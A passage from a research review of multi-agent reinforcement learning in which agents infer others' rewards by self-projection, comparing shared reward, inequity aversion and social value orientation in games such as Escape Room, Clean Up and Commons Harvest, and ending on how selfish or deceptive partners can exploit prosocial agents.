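where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s critic. The result is positive if the step went better for $j$ than agent $i$ would have expected in $j$'s place. Adding up these numbers over the following steps, with less weight on later ones, gives a score $q_{ij}$. With shared reward, agent $i$ replaces its own advantage $q_{ii}$ with

$$q_{ii} + \alpha\,\bar q_{i,-i},$$

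where $\bar q_{i,-i}$ is the average score of the others and $\alpha$ is a weight. An action becomes more likely if the others then do unexpectedly well.

The agent standardises each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then combines the scores. Otherwise, a beam penalty of 50 would far outweigh the reward from an apple. Standardising also removes most of the effect of a constant error in the inferred rewards. However, an update estimator doesn't maximise any fixed objective, so the limit on the value a shared-reward agent can lose through estimation errors doesn't apply to it.

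Inequity aversion works differently in the reward than in the policy update. A reward estimator that is ahead loses reward for as long as its lead lasts, so it can learn to avoid being ahead. An update estimator that is ahead loses no reward and only shifts weight from its own score to its neighbours' scores. With three agents and $\beta = 0.5$, an update estimator ahead of both others gives its own score a weight of 0.5 and each of theirs 0.25. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that preferences that compare agents belong in the reward, while shared reward is safer in the policy update.

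### The value look-ahead

A reward trace counts only what an agent has already earned. In Clean Up, an agent that has spent a while cleaning seems badly off, even if apples are about to grow for it. Some reward estimators therefore add a value look-ahead to the trace $e_{ij}$:

$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + w_V\,\gamma V_i(o_j'), \qquad w_V = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

The factor $w_V$ puts the two parts on the same scale. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the trace keeps 0.9 of its value at each step. An agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step has a trace close to 10 and a value close to 100, so $w_V$ is 0.1.

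The added value is what the observer would expect if it were in its neighbour's position, as in Empathic DQN. Here the critic has learned from the combined reward, so the value also includes the observer's social preference, which the neighbour may not share.

### Escape Room

The best possible collective return in five-agent Escape Room is 17, and selfish agents earned about 0. The table shows what the others achieved.

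| Social preference | True rewards | Estimate in policy update | Estimate in reward, no look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 17.0 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| Social value orientation | 14.9 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Inequity aversion | 17.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |

Agents could therefore solve only some versions of the game without the others' rewards. The 15.7 for update estimators with shared reward has a 95% interval of ±3.0, which seven runs at 17 and one at about 7 would give.

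Agents that estimated others' rewards, using either shared reward or social value orientation, never started to cooperate. Mohamed and colleagues explain that these agents never reached an open door, so their reward models never learned that the others could gain from one. The look-ahead gets learning started because the critic already assigns higher values to some positions than to others. Even with the look-ahead, agents with social value orientation reached only about half the optimum.

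The weight on other agents' rewards may also have contributed. After tuning, it was 0.1 for reward estimators with shared reward, compared with 1 for true-reward agents. Suppose two agents are already pulling the lever and two are at the door. If the fifth agent pulls too, the others' average reward rises from $-0.5$ to 4.5. At a weight of 0.1, this adds 0.5 to the fifth agent's shared reward, less than the 1 it loses by pulling, so even perfect estimates would not have made pulling worthwhile in that situation. But tuning would have led to a larger weight if one had worked better, so the weight is probably not the whole explanation.

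Inequity aversion may have worked because estimates of losses are enough to start it. Agents quickly learn that pulling the lever lowers their reward by 1. If two of an agent's four neighbours have pulled and it hasn't, it is ahead of both by 1. At the chosen weights ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$), it then loses 0.5 on that step and more on later ones, so it would soon lose less by pulling as well.

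For update estimators, social value orientation limits how much weight other agents can receive. At the chosen settings, the others' average score had about 1.2 times the weight of the agent's own score, while under shared reward it had 3 times the weight.

Mohamed and colleagues repeated the game with between two and twelve agents. At least one of 16 estimating variants reached the optimum at every size. Seven variants came within 10% of the optimum with two agents, but only two did with seven or more agents. Update estimators with shared reward reached 93% of the optimum with five agents, 69% with ten and 0% with twelve.

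Mohamed and colleagues attribute this decline to averaging, since each neighbour's score counts for less in a larger group, but averaging can't be the whole explanation. Agents that use true rewards also average over the others, and with shared reward they still reached the optimum of 45 with ten agents, while update estimators reached 31.

### Clean Up and its two classes

In Clean Up, every kind of estimator produced much more than selfish agents did. The table gives the results for five agents. Among the reward estimators, only those with inequity aversion had the look-ahead.

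| Agent | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Shared reward, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Shared reward, estimate in update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Shared reward, estimate in reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Social value orientation, estimate in update | 1,205 | 210 | 84 |
| Social value orientation, estimate in reward | 1,357 | 72 | 0 |
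| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimate in update | 590 | 102 | 40 |
| Inequity aversion, estimate in reward | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Some of the differences in collective return are too small to rely on. On the new seeds, true-reward agents with social value orientation earned a collective return of 1,710 with the setting tuned for Nash welfare, but 1,405 with the setting tuned for collective return. Three tuning seeds were evidently too few to find the setting with the higher collective return.

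Groups differed much more in how they divided the reward. The most productive groups split into agents that ate and agents that cleaned. Among true-reward agents with shared reward, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Shared reward doesn't penalize this inequality, because it counts only the average of the other agents' rewards.

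The split was less uneven for update estimators. Their two poorest agents still did 89% of the cleaning but received some apples. Reward estimators with shared reward also learned from inferred rewards, yet they divided the return as unevenly as true-reward agents. Equality therefore depended more on where the estimate entered learning than on whether the agents had true rewards.

Only the reward estimators with both inequity aversion and the look-ahead largely avoided the split. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% if all had cleaned equally. The group produced about 12% less than true-reward agents with shared reward, but its Nash welfare was nearly four times as high.

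This result depended on the look-ahead, which roughly doubled the collective return of inequity-averse reward estimators because an agent that was eating no longer seemed so far ahead of one that was cleaning. With shared reward, the look-ahead reduced the return by about 300. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this was because it rewarded agents for benefits that others had not yet received.

The same classes appeared in other group sizes. In groups of seven with true rewards and shared reward, the two poorest agents received nothing and the richest received 568. Among update estimators with shared reward, the two poorest did 86% of the cleaning and received 5% of the apples. Inequity-averse reward estimators again shared more evenly, and their two poorest did 34% of the cleaning and received 24% of the apples.

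### Whether estimates can beat true rewards

With inequity aversion in five-agent Clean Up, agents that estimated rewards earned 1,353 in total, including 252 for the poorest agent. Agents given the true rewards earned 964, including 96 for the poorest. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards hurt performance because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, so a strong penalty on being ahead makes it stop eating. With such a penalty, true-reward agents harvested nothing on any tuning seed, and a weak penalty was selected instead.

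But this problem comes from using a trace of past rewards, and accurate estimates would have it too. Only the estimators had the look-ahead to correct it. The look-ahead roughly doubled their return, so without it their return would have been only about 680, well below 964. Their estimates also tracked the true rewards closely, so the estimates themselves are unlikely to explain a 40% gain. Mohamed and colleagues report no full-view results for true-reward agents with both inequity aversion and the look-ahead, so the five-agent comparison doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards.

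Looking ahead may help true-reward agents too. Hughes and colleagues listed their inequity-averse agents' use of outcomes instead of predictions as a limitation. In the standard two-agent Clean Up, Wei and colleagues' forward-looking agents both became cleaners in six out of ten runs, compared with three for inequity-averse agents that used past rewards. When each agent instead maximised the average of both rewards, one cleaned and the other free-rode in all ten runs. However, Wei and colleagues also used a different formula for the social preference, so looking ahead may not explain the whole difference.

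The comparison by Mohamed and colleagues also changes with group size. The table gives results for inequity-averse agents in Clean Up, with 95% intervals for the collective return. The seven-agent runs used the settings that had the best Nash welfare in tuning.

| Group size | Source of rewards | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | 820 ± 37 | 265 | 216 |
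| 3 | Estimated, with look-ahead | 664 ± 213 | 211 | 160 |
| 5 | True | 964 ± 107 | 178 | 96 |
| 5 | Estimated, with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 270 | 252 |
| 7 | True | 345 ± 296 | 41 | 11 |
| 7 | Estimated, with look-ahead | 1,006 ± 133 | 141 | 100 |
| 7 | Estimated, no look-ahead | 1,069 ± 116 | 151 | 116 |

With three agents, true-reward agents had better averages on all three measures, even without the look-ahead, although the reward estimators' results varied widely. With seven agents, the estimators did far better with or without the look-ahead, so the look-ahead can't explain their lead. The same was true in Escape Room with ten agents, where the estimators reached the optimum with or without the look-ahead, while inequity-averse agents with true rewards earned only 3.8 out of a possible 45.

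These larger groups are the best evidence that estimates can help. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards exaggerate each comparison between agents, and that a larger group makes more comparisons, but they didn't test this explanation. The two kinds of agent also differed in other ways. In the seven-agent Clean Up groups, $\beta$ was 0.1 for the estimators and 0.03 for the true-reward agents. Only the estimators had a warm-up period. A fair test would give both the same weights, warm-up and look-ahead.

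With shared reward, true-reward agents produced more than update estimators at all three group sizes: 1,010 against 768 with three agents, 1,530 against 1,286 with five, and 2,609 against 1,953 with seven. Any advantage from using estimates therefore seems limited to inequity aversion.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, report another case in which agents without access to others' rewards beat agents that had it. Their method is for two players. Each agent learns a function $Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$, which gives its expected return when it takes action $a_i$ and the other player takes $a_j$. It also learns to predict the other player's response $\hat a_j$ to each of its own actions. It then chooses actions using

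$$Q_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \alpha\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i).$$

The second term swaps the two actions, so the agent values the outcome as if it were in the other player's position. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, defecting alone gives 4 and cooperating alone gives 0. Counting only immediate rewards, an agent that expects the other player to cooperate values cooperating at $3 + 3\alpha$ and defecting at $4 + 0\alpha$, so it cooperates if $\alpha$ is at least 1/3. As with the update estimators, concern for the other player affects only the policy, and $Q_i$ still learns from the agent's own reward.

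Pairs of these agents reached the best total return in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and a Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players name numbers and the one with the lower number gets a bonus. They also did so when the two players had different payoffs, as long as both ranked the outcomes in the same order. In a small two-player version of Clean Up, they had the highest total return of all the methods tested and divided it almost equally. QMIX, which trains both agents to maximise their total reward, also had a high total return but divided it unequally.

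This is weak evidence against sharing rewards, because QMIX also failed to reach the best total in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players want to maximise the total, each should cooperate whatever the other does, because cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other defects. QMIX's failure must therefore come from how it learned, not from the rewards it received. The small Clean Up game is a better test, though Morri and colleagues ran it on only five seeds.

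Inequity-averse agents may also tolerate some inaccuracy in the others' traces. Demir and colleagues tested one method in which agents learn the traces of neighbours they can see, and neighbours pass on older figures for agents that are out of view. They report that agents did about as well with this information as with up-to-date traces for everyone. The figures still came from true rewards, however, so the test covers delays more than estimation errors.

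### Commons Harvest

True-reward agents had their clearest advantage in seven-agent Commons Harvest, where the reward model was weakest. The last column of the table is the average step, out of 1,000, at which agents ate apples. A later average means the group left apples to regrow.

| Agent | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 30 | 28 | 46 |
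| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 27 | 3 | 349 |
| Shared reward, true rewards | 657 | 6 | 1 | 195 |
| Shared reward, estimate in update | 416 | 36 | 9 | 195 |
| Inequity aversion, estimate in reward with look-ahead | 271 | 15 | 0 | 77 |
| Control with no concern for others | 302 | 42 | 31 | 108 |

Update estimators with shared reward did learn restraint, producing almost twice as much as selfish agents and eating apples about four times later on average. Mohamed and colleagues explain that when an agent strips a patch, its critic lowers the value of its neighbours' positions. This turns their scores negative and makes the agent less likely to strip a patch again.

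Most of the additional reward that true-reward agents produced went to a single agent. With shared reward, one agent received about 560 of the group's 657, so the Nash welfare was lower than for selfish agents. The update estimators had a higher Nash welfare than selfish agents, but their poorest agent received less than a third as much as the poorest selfish agent.

The control shows that high Nash welfare doesn't require a social preference. It uses social value orientation at an angle of 0 degrees, which only rescales the agent's own reward, yet it had the highest Nash welfare and the highest return for the poorest agent of any version. Mohamed and colleagues therefore don't treat Nash welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation. The control's collective return was also 91 higher than that of selfish agents. The update estimators' collective return was 205 higher than that of selfish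 agents but 114 higher than the control's, with overlapping 95% intervals in the comparison with the control.

Inequity-averse agents with true rewards had an average collective return of −1,935, because an agent averse to being behind has a reason to use its beam on whoever is ahead. Returns varied widely between runs. The 95% interval of ±4,576 is consistent with seven runs near zero and one at about −15,500, which would take around 300 beam hits in one episode. Reward estimators with shared reward and no look-ahead averaged −1,604. Their interval is consistent with one similarly low run and seven at around 390, close to the result for update estimators. If so, these agents often learned restraint but sometimes failed catastrophically.

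Larger groups collapsed this way more often. With nine agents, every version with a social preference ended with a large negative return, except update estimators with social value orientation.

### Taking turns at the lever

In Escape Room, even in the best groups, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Each time, three of the five agents lost 1 and the other two earned 10. At least three agents must pull the lever, so a single episode can't be fair, but agents could take turns over many episodes.

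To encourage this, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's average return per episode. The agent uses its true rewards for its own entry and inferred rewards for the others. It then calculates how far ahead it has been:

$$\text{ahead}_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s average lead over the others, counting zero for anyone it is not ahead of. The scale $c_i$ is the size of agent $i$'s own average return plus the mean size of the others' average returns. The agent reduces each of its positive rewards by the fraction $\kappa \times \text{ahead}_i$, where $\kappa$ sets how strong the reduction is.

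Suppose two agents, including agent $i$, always leave through the door, and the other three always pull the lever. Agent $i$ leads each of those three by 11, so $a_i = 33/4 = 8.25$. The scale is $10 + (10+1+1+1)/4 = 13.25$, and $\text{ahead}_i$ is about 0.38. At $\kappa = 1$, leaving through the door is worth 6.2 to agent $i$ instead of 10. At $\kappa = 4$, it is worth $-5.3$, so the agent would do better to stay inside.

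The reduction begins only after some agent has averaged a reward of more than 2 per episode. When it applied from the start, it discouraged the first agents that earned any reward, and groups never learned to cooperate.

With the record, inequity-averse reward estimators in groups of five shared the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent's return rose from −1 to 1.3 and the Nash welfare from 6.96 to 7.50, but the collective return fell from 17 to 13.1. Mohamed and colleagues also tried the record with update estimators in groups of three and five, and with reward estimators in groups of seven. In each case, the agents shared the lever in at least six of eight runs, compared with none without the record, and groups reached 71% to 80% of the optimum.

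Groups lost the rest because their agents didn't coordinate. Each agent pulled the lever only some of the time, apparently without regard to what the others would do. In one group of five, agents pulled on the first step with an average probability of 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull with probability $10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 = 0.18$, which is also the share Mohamed and colleagues observed. If fewer than three pull, the door stays shut, and if more than three pull, some agents give up reward unnecessarily.

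Better information about the past didn't help. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced the private records with one shared record of true returns, the collective return of update estimators in groups of five barely changed, from 13.52 to 13.49. Letting agents see their own standing before they acted also made no difference. The agents seem to need a way to agree on who pulls next more than they need a better estimate of who has given up reward in the past.

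In Clean Up, cleaning is continuous work with no obvious way to take turns, and the record helped little. Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 settings with update estimators, and none improved on the original by more than the variation between seeds. The four strongest settings cut the collective return from 1,551 to between 481 and 830 without helping the poorest agent.

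## What happens when agents see or value things differently

Mohamed and colleagues also removed the two conditions that suited self-projection in their main experiments, one at a time. In one set of runs, each agent saw only its immediate surroundings instead of the whole map. In another, some agents got more reward from apples than others.

### A smaller window

With the full view, an agent in Clean Up sees a 47-by-47-cell window centred on itself, which covers the whole 25-by-18 map from any position. The partial view cuts this to 15 by 15. During training the agents still receive one another's observations, but each observation now shows only the area around the agent it came from. An agent eating in the orchard may receive a cleaner's observation that shows almost nothing but river and waste.

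Mohamed and colleagues retuned each kind of agent for the smaller view and trained it for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. Some agents acted only on their current observation, while others had a memory of earlier steps in both the policy and the critic. The reward model had no memory in either case.

The reward estimates in Clean Up stayed as accurate as before, correlating at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. An agent eats an apple at the centre of its own window, so even a small window shows the event. But the inequity-averse reward estimators with the value look-ahead, which had shared Clean Up most evenly under the full view, harvested no apples with the smaller window. Adding memory raised their harvest to about 400 apples, compared with 1,353 under the full view.

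Two further comparisons help to locate the problem. The table gives the apples harvested by inequity-averse groups without memory.

| Source of rewards | No look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 111 | 0 |
| True | 573 | 0 |

The groups with true rewards also collapsed once they had the look-ahead, so the failure doesn't require bad reward estimates. But removing the look-ahead helped the estimators only a little. They harvested 111 apples, fewer than the 248 that selfish agents harvested with the full view. This may be partly because the estimators kept the weights chosen for use with the look-ahead, whereas the true-reward agents that harvested 573 apples had weights tuned for doing without it.

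The look-ahead uses the observer's own critic to value what the neighbour sees. With the full view, every observation shows both the orchard and the river, so the critic has been trained on observations like the neighbour's. With the small window, an agent that rarely visits the river has had little chance to learn what a view of it is worth. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the critic estimates the neighbour's prospects wrongly and that the agent then reacts to a gap that doesn't exist.

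Suppose an agent that is eating has a trace of 2 and can expect a future return of 50, while an agent that is cleaning has a trace of 0 but can expect 60 because apples are about to grow. The look-ahead weights future returns by about a tenth, so the eater scores about 7 and the cleaner about 6. If the eater's critic looks at the cleaner's view and estimates a return of 10 instead of 60, the cleaner's score falls to about 1. The eater then appears to lead by about 6 instead of 1, even though both traces are exactly right, and the simplest way for it to reduce that lead is to stop eating.

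Looking ahead can work even when an agent sees only a small window, if it has better information. Wei and colleagues' forward-looking agents also saw only 15 by 15 cells, but they used the actual rewards that others later received, so no critic had to estimate the value of an unfamiliar view.

### Why the policy update held up

Update estimators with shared reward kept cooperating. In Clean Up, they harvested about 1,280 apples without memory, which was almost the same as with the full view, and 1,725 with memory. True-reward agents with shared reward harvested more, about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but their poorest agent got nothing in either case. The update estimators with memory had the highest Nash welfare of any group, at 224.

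These agents also apply their critic to their neighbours' small windows, so they make similar mistakes about value. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that such an error only adds noise to the policy update. The error also matters less there because an update estimator uses the change in a neighbour's value from one step to the next. If its critic undervalues the neighbour's surroundings by 50 on both steps, the errors almost cancel, leaving $-0.99 \times 50 + 50 = 0.5$. Standardising the scores then removes any part of the error that stays constant. In the look-ahead, the same mistake lowers the neighbour's score by about 5 on every step.

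However, the agents that kept cooperating used shared reward and those whose cooperation collapsed used inequity aversion, so the two groups differed in more than where the estimate entered learning. Shared reward doesn't depend on comparing agents' rewards, so a wrongly estimated gap between them doesn't directly affect it.

In Commons Harvest, update estimators with shared reward collected 646 apples without memory and 482 with it, compared with 187 for selfish agents. To test whether the agents with memory needed more training, Mohamed and colleagues doubled it to 14 million steps. The estimators barely improved, and they lost their usual advantage in fairness. True-reward agents with shared reward kept improving in both collective return and Nash welfare, and one of their settings left the poorest agent better off than any group of estimators did.

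Tuning for the partial-view results was also limited, with two seeds per setting instead of three. At the setting chosen this way, selfish agents with memory harvested only three apples in Clean Up. That low harvest probably reflects the tuning procedure more than the effect of memory.

### Apples worth twice as much

In the second test, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of the five agents in Clean Up a reward of 2 per apple, while the other three still got 1. All agents kept the settings that had worked best when all five got the same reward per apple.

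Self-projection can't recover the true rewards in this game. Each agent infers that everyone gets the same reward per apple as it does, either 1 or 2. If all five have eaten the same number of apples, each infers that their rewards are equal, although two have earned twice as much as the rest. Inequity aversion based on these estimates therefore favours equal numbers of apples rather than equal rewards.

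Agents that know the true values could do something else, depending on their social preference. Suppose a group harvests 1,500 apples:

| Division of the apples | Each high-value agent earns | Each low-value agent earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apples | 600 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Equal rewards | 375 | 375 | 1,875 |
| All to the high-value agents | 1,500 | 0 | 3,000 |

Strong inequity aversion favours equal rewards, which require the low-value agents to eat twice as many apples as the others. Shared reward with a large enough weight favours giving all the apples to the high-value agents.

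Neither happened in the experiment. With every social preference, and with either true or inferred rewards, the high-value agents ate about as many apples on average as the low-value ones, so they earned about twice as much. True-reward groups left slightly more of the cleaning to the low-value agents, but the runs varied too much to count this as an effect. In some of those runs, a single agent ate more than 700 apples. Inequity-averse estimators with the look-ahead divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally in every run.

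The poorest agent again earned more in groups that estimated rewards: 101 instead of 1 with shared reward, 121 instead of 16 with social value orientation, and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion. So self-projection was still useful when its estimates of the others' rewards were wrong.

But the test can't show whether self-projection misleads agents, because that requires a comparison with agents that know the true values and act on them. Unlike the estimators, the true-reward agents knew that two of them got more from each apple, but they didn't act on it.

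Mohamed and colleagues say that a real test needs a preference that responds to differences in value when agents can see them, such as inequity aversion based on true rewards with a strong penalty on being ahead. High-value agents with that preference should leave more apples to the others. If they did, and estimators with the same weights still divided the apples equally, the gap between the two groups would measure the harm done by self-projection. Running both groups again with apples worth 1 to everyone would show how much of that gap came from other causes.

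True-reward agents with a strong penalty on being ahead stopped eating even in the ordinary version of Clean Up, so the experiment would first need a setup in which they cooperate. Giving them the look-ahead under the full view might be enough, since it prevented the same problem in the agents that estimate rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues propose that an agent correct its estimates by starting from its own reward model and adjusting it to fit what the other agents do, much as EMOTE adapts the learner's values to an agent with different goals. However, behaviour may not reveal a difference in the scale of rewards, since doubling all of a selfish neighbour's rewards leaves its best policy unchanged.

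### The false-consensus effect in people

Mohamed and colleagues connect their test to the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences.

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three that share a grade. Students who preferred to write alone estimated that 67% of their peers would also prefer this, while students who preferred groups estimated that 46% would prefer to write alone. Averaged over the four stories, the corresponding estimates were 66% and 49%. In a second study, on habits, fears and expectations, 32 of 34 items showed the same pattern.

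The effect is relative, so someone with an unusual taste may know that it is unusual and still think it is more common than other people think it is. *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people start from their own perspective and adjust away from it step by step. Participants took longer to say that another person would perceive something differently than to say that the person would perceive it the same way. Their bias grew under time pressure and shrank when they had an incentive to be accurate.

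A self-projecting agent also starts from its own reward when it estimates another agent's, but it never adjusts that estimate, even with more time or incentive. Mohamed and colleagues built this bias into the method, so the open question is how much it changes a group's behavior.

### Agents with unequal rewards or abilities

True rewards can mislead agents too. Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric if the players' payoffs differ for mutual cooperation, mutual defection, defecting alone or cooperating alone. They use the example of two prisoners with different criminal records to show how inequity aversion can reward betrayal in such a dilemma. They then test the problem in two longer games, each with one version where the agents' rewards differ and one where their abilities differ.

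In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent share a grid where coins of both colours appear. An agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In the version with unequal rewards, one agent gets 1.5 per coin and the other gets 0.5. An agent whose coin is taken by the other loses 3 if it is the high-reward agent and 1 if it is the low-reward agent.

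Selfish agents took every coin they could reach and earned about zero, because their gains and losses cancelled out. If each agent takes half the coins regardless of colour, then for every two coins the high-reward agent gains 1.5 from its own and loses an average of 1.5 from the other's. For the low-reward agent, the gain and the loss are both 0.5. Ordinary inequity aversion made the agents somewhat more cooperative, and social value orientation helped only slightly.

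The other game is a ten-agent version of Commons Harvest in which a beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. Five agents get a reward of 1.5 per apple and five get 0.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

The penalty for being behind was much larger than the reward from apples. Suppose every agent eats one apple every ten steps. The reward traces then average about 1.4 for the high-reward agents and 0.5 for the low-reward ones. Demir and colleagues set the weight on being behind to $\alpha = 3$, so a low-reward agent loses about 1.5 per step because five agents are ahead of it, and gains only 0.05 per step from apples. To catch up, it would have to eat three times as many apples as a high-reward agent. Eating still reduces the penalty, so it isn't obvious why these agents gave up. Perhaps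 they found it hard to learn from the apples because the penalty stayed large whatever they did.

Social value orientation led to a different failure. The two types of agent fired their beams equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were aiming at high-reward agents, because removing one narrows the gap in rewards. An agent could do this even if it knew everyone's rewards perfectly.

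Unequal abilities also affected the results. In one version of Coins, when one particular agent took a coin of the other agent's colour, only coins of the first agent's colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Among selfish agents, this apparent advantage was a handicap, because the other agent took most of those coins, and each one it took reduced the first agent's reward by 2. In one version of Commons Harvest, half the agents had a wider beam, and ordinary inequity aversion increased the difference in returns between them and the other agents.

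Differences in ability would also be a problem for the look-ahead. An agent with a wide beam can correctly infer that a neighbour gets a reward of 1 from an apple. But if it applies its own critic to the neighbour's position, it values that position as if the neighbour had a wide beam too.

### The correction and what it still requires

Demir and colleagues make three changes. First, agents compare the scores described earlier, which place each trace within its agent's own range, instead of raw traces. Second, the designer multiplies the social preference of each type of agent by a separate number, so that agents with more influence on the environment have stronger social preferences. For inequity aversion in Commons Harvest, this multiplier was 4 for low-reward and standard agents and 6 for those with high rewards or wide beams. Third, agents receive local feedback instead of having access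 to everyone's traces.

With all three changes, agents in both versions of Coins learned to collect mostly their own coins, faster than they did with the ordinary preferences. In Commons Harvest, low-reward agents kept moving and no longer singled out the high-reward agents, and agents with wide and narrow beams earned similar returns.

These experiments don't show how much each change contributed. They compare ordinary preferences with versions that have all three changes, and the multipliers also made inequity aversion at least four times as strong. The designer has to choose these multipliers in advance, which requires knowing what types of agent will be present.

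Local feedback works as follows. At every step, each agent:

1. Updates its record of every agent it can't see. It finds the visible neighbour with the most recent record of that agent, and copies the score and the time it dates from.
2. Updates its own trace from its true reward and computes its own score.
3. Copies the current score of every agent it can see, and notes the time.

Suppose agent A can see B, and B can see C, but A can't see C. At step 100, B copies C's score. At step 101, A copies that score from B, so A's information about C is one step old, and it would be older if the chain were longer.

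The records that Demir and colleagues call estimates are copies, some of them out of date. The method requires every agent to measure its true reward, track its own range, and make its score available to any agent that sees it. Every agent must also store dated scores for all the others and pass them on. The method removes the need for a channel that connects everyone at every step. It also keeps the raw amounts private, since a neighbour that sees a score of 0.25 can't tell whether the range runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 50. But neighbours have nothing to copy from an agent that doesn't report a score, such as a car from another manufacturer.

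The evidence that local feedback is good enough comes only from Commons Harvest, because agents see 11 by 11 cells, which covers the entire grid in Coins, according to the extended version of the paper. In Commons Harvest, the copied scores were soon only slightly out of date on average. Still, the experiments include no agents with corrected scores and full access to everyone's traces, so they don't measure how much performance is lost by using only local feedback.

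An observer might be able to work out a neighbour's score by self-projection, without any report from the neighbour. Suppose the observer gets a reward of 1 per apple and the neighbour gets 2. The observer's estimates of the neighbour's trace, and of that trace's highest and lowest values, are half the true figures, but the score is still correct because it is a ratio. Neither Mohamed and colleagues nor Demir and colleagues tested this combination of self-projection and the score. It would work only if the observer could see what happens to the neighbour, as in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, and the two agents' rewards differed only in scale. If the neighbour also got reward from cleaning the river and the observer didn't, the observer would infer no reward for that work, and rescaling couldn't correct the error.

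## How other agents can exploit the estimate

The errors described so far were accidents, but a partner that benefits from a prosocial agent's help may also cause errors on purpose. A selfish partner gains from any agent whose concern is unconditional, even one that knows the partner's rewards exactly. A strategic partner can gain more by misleading the agent about those rewards. Better estimates would reduce the gains from deception, but not the gains from exploiting the agent's unconditional concern.

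### Exploitation without deception

Albarracin and colleagues measured how much unconditional concern for a partner reduces an agent's payoff when the payoffs are known. Two agents played 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner 0. Each agent gave its partner's payoff a fixed weight $\lambda$ and its own payoff a weight of $1-\lambda$.

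When both agents had the same weight $\lambda$, they cooperated in 53% of rounds at $\lambda = 0.4$, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. But when an agent with a weight of 0.6 met one with a weight of 0, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned about 5 less than its partner in every round.

The payoffs explain why it didn't stop. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner cooperates. By cooperating instead of defecting, the agent gives up $1+p$ and its partner gains $4-p$. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate if

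$$\lambda(4-p) > (1-\lambda)(1+p), \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda > \frac{1+p}{5}.$$

The agent needs a weight above 0.4 to cooperate if it is sure that its partner will cooperate, but only above 0.2 if it is sure that its partner will defect. Learning that a partner always defects therefore makes the agent more willing to cooperate, because it gives up less reward by cooperating with a defector and the defector gains more.

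The agents could also learn during play how their partner usually behaved and how much it cared about others. With a caring partner ($\lambda = 0.7$), this raised mutual cooperation by at most about 6 percentage points, from 46.9% to 52.8%. Learning didn't protect an agent from a selfish partner. As Albarracin and colleagues point out, an agent with a fixed weight can't withdraw its concern, however well it predicts what its partner will do. Selfish partners didn't need good predictions to exploit such an agent. They came out 4.99 ahead per round whether or not they could learn about their opponent, but the gap could never exceed 5, so learning had almost no room to increase it.

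Language models trained to maximise a shared total were vulnerable in the same way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduced Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each at 1. After exchanging messages, both players state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

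The players do best together if they reveal their hands honestly and give every coin to the player who values it more, which earns each an average of 50 per round. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 when they played each other. When they played models trained only on their own rewards, they earned 17.5 and the selfish models earned 50.6. Two selfish models playing each other earned 27.5 each, so a selfish model earned nearly twice as much with a cooperative partner.

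The selfish models did this without having learned to lie. In training, they stated their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. The cooperative models also gave away more than the shared total required. If they had asked for all ten coins whenever they had the winning hand, they would have earned at least 25 on average.

An accurate estimate can make an accommodating agent lose more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models in negotiations moved their offers towards what they believed their partner wanted, without securing matching gains on their own priorities. When one side knew more about its partner than the other did, the better-informed side tended to get less in return for its concessions.

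### Dividing ten apples

A partner that can influence the estimate can also gain by lying, but the most profitable lie depends on the agent's social preference. The following example is a direct calculation, not a published result.

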